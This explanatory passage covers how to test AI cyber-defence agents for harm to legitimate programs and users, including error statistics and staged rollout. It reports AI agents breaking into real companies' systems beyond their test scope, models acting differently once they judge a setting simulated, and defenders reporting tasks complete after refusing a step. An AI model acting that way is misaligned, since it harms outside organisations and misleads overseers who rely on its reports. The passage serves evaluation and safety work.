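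Agents can also harm a legitimate teammate if they decide that it is compromised and cut it off. The survey describes a system called GUARDIAN that maps how agents interact and flags suspicious patterns such as collusion. It might also flag honest agents that cooperate closely.

Misread messages are another possible cause of friendly fire. The o3-mini defender sometimes removed processes or blocked traffic after a teammate reported a compromise. Castro and colleagues found that in several cases it misread these reports, for example by attributing a message from agent 3 to agent 4. They do not report that this led to a wrongful block, but such a mistake could lead a defender to cut off a healthy zone.

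Requiring a vote before isolating a team member can protect honest members, but it protects them less if an attacker controls a voter or the voters make the same mistakes. Suppose a team of five isolates a member when at least three of the other four suspect it, and each wrongly suspects an honest member 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the team will wrongly isolate an honest member in about one in 2,000 votes. If an attacker controls one voter and always votes for isolation, this rises to about one in 140. If all four voters use the same model and make the same mistakes, it rises to one in 20, the same rate as if one of them decided alone.

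### Training a model to weigh authorisation

A language model that defends a network or screens requests also has to learn how permission changes the right response. Anyone can claim to be authorised, so training could teach the model to rely on a permission record that the user cannot edit, rather than on the user's claim.

The most useful training examples would be sets of requests that differ only in the permission. In one version, a record allows a tester to scan a server today. In the others, the permission has expired, covers a different server, or is only claimed in the user's message. The model should run the scan in the first case and decline in the rest. When the permission is only claimed, it should also ask for proof rather than treat the user as an attacker.

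Training has to penalise both unauthorised actions and refusals to help approved users. If it penalises only unauthorised actions, the model can score well by refusing everything, like an agent whose λ is too high. If it rewards only helpfulness to approved users, the model may learn to answer anyone.

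## Testing a defender against friends as well as attackers

A defender trained on permitted and forbidden scans may have learned to check permissions, or it may only recognise its training examples. Its operator can find out which by testing it on cases that were not in its training data. Besides counting how many attacks succeed, the test needs to include programs that the defender ought to leave alone.

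### Who should be in the test

Before a company lets a defender isolate machines, it can write down what the defender may do and how much each action would harm a friend. It can then build a copy of its network, cut off from the internet, and fill it with simulated users and programs that have jobs to finish. It can list the attackers among them in a file the defender cannot read. Five kinds of simulated user or program are likely to expose different mistakes.

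| Counterpart | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Known friend | The company's backup program, with a valid key | Leave it alone |
| Unfamiliar friend | A new supplier's repair tool, with a valid permission | Allow the permitted work |
| Neutral without credentials | A customer with an old browser | Give ordinary access |
| Impostor | A program that copies the backup program's name but lacks its key | Stop it |
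| Friend that an attacker has taken over | The real backup program, sending files to a thief | Stop the theft but keep the backups running if possible |

The unfamiliar friends should come from people who had no part in training the defender. Otherwise, they may share the habits of the friends it already knows. When a friend has been taken over, the defender misses an attack if it ignores the friend and does needless harm if it shuts the friend down completely.

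A test usually contains a much larger share of attackers than a real network. Suppose a defender faces 500 friends and 500 attackers, and isolates 1% of the friends and 99% of the attackers. It isolates 5 friends and 495 attackers, so 99% of its isolations are correct. With the same error rates on a network with 100 malicious sessions in a million, it would isolate about 10,000 harmless sessions and 99 malicious ones, so only about 1% of its isolations would be correct. Testers should therefore report the error rate for each kind of counterpart, so that operators can apply their own base rate.

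### The same action with and without permission

In a matched pair of tests, a program does the same thing twice and only its permission differs. For example, a hired tester's program scans 40 servers twice, from the same machine and at the same speed. In one run its permission is valid, and in the other it expired the day before.

Suppose one defender stops 90 of 100 unauthorised scans and 90 of the 100 matching authorised ones, while another stops 80 of the unauthorised scans and 5 of the authorised ones. A test that used only attacks would rank the first defender higher, although it stops authorised scans just as often as unauthorised ones. The second defender misses ten more attacks but lets through 85 more authorised scans.

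Testers need to reset the network and clear leftover alerts between the two runs. They should also vary which run comes first and repeat each pair.

Anthropic ran a similar test on an AI model acting as an attacker. During a security exercise, its model Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers restarted the model from points partway through the exercise and added clues that the attack was not authorised, it went ahead significantly less often. This shows that the model could take authorisation into account, but an added clue may be easier to notice than an expired date in a permission record.

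### Four measures

The first measure is harm to friends per encounter, weighted by severity. An encounter is one complete job, such as a backup or a customer's order. Counting every log entry as an encounter would make almost any defender look harmless.

By the earlier figures, throttling a friend does 0.5 units of harm and isolating one does 5. A defender that throttles 20 friends and isolates 4 in 1,000 encounters does 30 units of harm, or 0.03 per encounter. A defender that isolates 6 friends and throttles none makes a quarter as many mistakes but does the same harm.

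Time to undo is measured from the mistake until the friend is working again, which may be long after somebody lifts the block. If nine friends are working again after 5 minutes and a tenth after 10 hours, the median is 5 minutes and the mean is about an hour. Neither figure shows the 10-hour wait, so testers should report the longest delay too.

An attack counts as missed if it reaches its goal, even if the defender isolates the attacker afterwards. The tester has to check the machines to see whether the attack succeeded, not rely on the defender's account. Campbell and colleagues warn that a defensive agent whose model refuses a step may leave a system exposed while reporting that the task is complete.

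The last measure is the share of their work that friends complete. It includes harm that never appears in a list of blocks, such as jobs that ran too slowly to be useful. Attackers also stop people from working, so the tester needs to run the same jobs under four conditions. The results might look like this:

| Jobs that friends completed | No attack | Attack under way |
|---|---|---|
| Defender off | 98% | 70% |
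| Defender on | 93% | 90% |

This defender lowers friends' scores by 5 percentage points when there is no attack and raises them by 20 during one. By this measure alone, it is worth running only if attacks are under way more than a fifth of the time. But the theft of a database may not interrupt anyone's work, so missed attacks need to be measured separately.

### Why harm and missed attacks belong together

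A defender that never acts could look perfect if its maker published only how much harm it did to friends, as could one that isolates everybody if its maker published only how many attacks it missed.

Combining the two kinds of harm into a single score is not a good solution, because the result depends on how common attacks are. The next table compares four hypothetical defenders on a network with a million sessions a day, assuming each wrongful isolation does 5 units of harm and each missed attack does 20.

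| Defender | Friends isolated | Attacks missed | Total harm with 100 attacks | Total harm with 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0% | 100% | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Cautious | 0.1% | 30% | 5,600 | 65,000 |
| Aggressive | 1% | 5% | 50,100 | 59,500 |
| Isolates everybody | 100% | 0% | 5 million | 5 million |

On the quiet day, the defender that never acts is the best of the four. With 10,000 attacks, the aggressive defender is slightly better than the cautious one. An operator can work out which defender is best for its own network if it knows both error rates, but not if it has only a total from somebody else's test.

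Some training simulators have the same problem. In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023) trained defenders whose reward was the opposite of the attacker's. They acknowledge that a defender facing a poor attacker would score well for doing nothing. They added a large penalty if less than 60% of the network remained available, but a defender that took down a third of the network would have lost no points.

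### How many encounters are enough

Suppose a defender makes no mistakes in 1,000 encounters with friends. This does not mean that its error rate is zero. If the true rate is r and the encounters are independent, the chance of no mistakes in n encounters is:

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

A defender with an error rate of 3/n has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in n encounters, so a tester who sees none can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 encounters without a mistake, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 wrongful actions a day on a network with a million harmless sessions a day.

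To support a claim of no more than one mistake in 10,000 encounters, a tester needs about 30,000 encounters without a mistake. A single mistake among them would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about one in 6,300, and the tester would need about 47,000 encounters in total to support the original claim. If the designers fix the fault and rerun the same encounters, a clean result shows mainly that they fixed that fault. They need new encounters to re-estimate the error rate.

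Repeated encounters with one friend provide less evidence because they are not independent. If a defender recognises a backup program on Monday, it will probably recognise it on Tuesday. Thirty thousand nights with that program would reveal very little about how the defender treats a new repair tool.

A standard approximation for the effective number of encounters is:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

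Here m is the number of encounters with each friend, and ρ measures how alike the results with the same friend are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. Suppose the tester uses 100 friends 300 times each. If ρ is 0.1, the 30,000 encounters count as only about 970 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.3% instead of 0.01%. If ρ is 1, they count as 100, and the bound is 3%. The tester can't estimate ρ from a test with no mistakes, so they must take it from earlier tests or assume a cautious value.

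The same arithmetic applies to missed attacks, but realistic attacks take longer to run. In Prinos and Brush's laboratory, each simulated attack on the whole network took one to two hours. Running 30,000 of them one after another would take three to seven years. Claims about very low miss rates will therefore usually rest on shorter or simpler attacks.

### What existing tests measure

While evaluating AI agents that choose settings for Microsoft Defender XDR, Prinos and Brush also found evidence of harm to friends. One rule the agents switched on was supposed to prevent the theft of passwords from a computer's memory. The test attacker tried this 370 times, and the rule fired 55 times, according to the log. A standard Windows background process or Microsoft's cloud management software, not the attacker's tools, triggered at least 42 of those 55. Counting all 55 as stopped attacks would credit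 the rule with protection it may not have given.

Nobody was using the laboratory's computers, so the test could not show whether the blocks would have interrupted anyone's work. The log also lists each process at most once an hour for this kind of rule, so a friend that the rule blocked 50 times in an hour would appear only once.

The product contains more than one defender, which makes it harder to assign responsibility. In six of the eight trials, at least 85% of the recorded blocks came from Microsoft's own automation rather than the rules the agents had chosen. Testers need to record which component acted, or they may adjust the wrong one.

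The results can also go out of date quickly. Two tests run two days apart with the same settings produced 111 and 991 automatic blocks. Leftover alerts may explain part of the increase, since there were far fewer blocks after Prinos and Brush began clearing them. All these results come from one laboratory, one product and one attacking program.

Tests of AI models' refusals come closer to measuring harm to friends. Campbell and colleagues list three earlier benchmarks: OR-Bench measures only wrongful refusals, FORTRESS also measures successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and CyberSecEval 2 includes a false refusal rate for artificial security tasks. Their own study of defensive refusal bias used requests from a real competition. They also recommend measuring how refusals affect the user's work and whether a model takes proper account of authorisation.

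In all four, however, a model answers requests from a user. None tests what happens when a defender encounters another program already at work. CAGE Challenge 4 includes such encounters, but its benign agents all follow one script.

None of these tests compares how a defender treats unfamiliar friends, impostors, and friends that an attacker has taken over, and none reports how long wrongly blocked friends took to resume work. They also leave out encounters between two companies' defenders, each of which might mistake the other's investigation for an attack.

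### From simulation to a live network

A defender that does well in a simulator may fail on real machines. Kunz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the developers of CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE Challenges, trained agents in simulation and then moved them to a network of three virtual machines with professional security tools. About a third of the transfers failed. A company's network is far more varied, its users change their habits, and its equipment does not always execute commands.

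AI models are also hard to test because they may behave differently when they believe they are being tested. Anthropic recreated one of its security incidents in simulation, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs. In each of those runs, they first stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. This makes it hard to infer what they would do on a network they believed to be real. A defender might likewise isolate machines freely in a test because it assumes that nobody depends on them.

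Operators usually give the defender power in stages, starting with observation. At first, the defender runs on the live network and only records what it would have done, as in Microsoft's audit mode, and people check a sample of its decisions. A network with a million sessions a day would supply 30,000 encounters in less than an hour, although many would come from the same few machines.

Observation is a poor way to measure missed attacks, so staged attacks are still necessary. If one session in 10,000 is malicious, people could check 1,000 of the sessions that the defender would have allowed and probably find no attacks. Observation also cannot show what happens after a block. For example, the blocked program might keep retrying and set off more alarms.

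In the second stage, the defender may take mild actions that expire, such as throttling, while someone is on duty to reverse them. The company could let it act on half the machines, chosen at random, and only observe on the others. If people complete less work on the machines where it acts, the defender is probably the reason. The company also gets its first realistic figures for time to undo from this stage.

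The company can allow the defender to take full action, including isolation, once it has stayed within preset limits for both harm to friends and missed attacks. After a major update, the defender should go back to an earlier stage. Since a supplier may change a product without telling customers, the company can also send a few known friends through the live network every hour and watch for a sudden rise in blocks.

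### Protecting outsiders from the test

Testing a defender requires a capable attacker, and this is increasingly an AI model with some of its safeguards switched off. The models that broke into real organisations' systems in 2026 were of this kind, although they were being tested on their own attacking skills. The organisations were neutral, so any harm to them was collateral damage. It was hardly friendly fire, because the models were acting as attackers and weren't defending anyone.

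The first case to become public was the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's models were looking for answers to their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. During the incident, the agents discussed tasks with one another without permission, and 93% of those tasks were from the unsolved group. OpenAI concludes that hard tasks with no safe way to give up were one of the main causes.

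Anthropic then searched its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 runs had entered the systems of three organisations. At that rate, a tester who made 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing such a run. Four of the six came from a single exercise, whose fictional target shared its name with a real company, so the errors were not independent. The two organisations that Anthropic could contact had not noticed the intrusions.

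The search had missed some records, and Anthropic later found a seventh run. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that this test also used a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Irregular ran the tests for both Anthropic and Google, and in both cases somebody had left internet access open by mistake. METR (2026) found no evidence of such break-ins in an initial scan of its own tests.

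The developers disagree about how far to blame the models. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real, and that its behavior was not misalignment. Anthropic at first explained its own cases similarly, but by September it had concluded that its models had also dismissed evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued their tasks recklessly. Both companies may be right, since the models did not all behave alike, but Anthropic's change of mind is a reason to be wary of any explanation based on a quick review.

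The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI found no resulting harm, partly because a person outside the institute recognised the most serious attempt and refused to go along with it. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran, but general security monitoring eventually raised an alarm, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour.

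Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for organisations that test its models without the usual safeguards. The test environment should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. They should confirm that every task has a solution and tell the model exactly which systems it may touch. They should also write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The second sentence was false in Anthropic's incidents and may have led the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

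A live monitor should end any run that goes beyond the permitted systems. It should check the model's network activity as well as its explanations. Anthropic found that some monitors reading a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

A defender under test can also harm outsiders. If the simulated attacker uses a real company's address, the defender might report that address to a shared blocklist, and other defenders would then refuse the company's traffic. The test environment therefore has to intercept the defender's reports and complaints as well as the attacker's traffic. Testers can also use addresses and domain names that internet standards reserve for examples, which no company can own.
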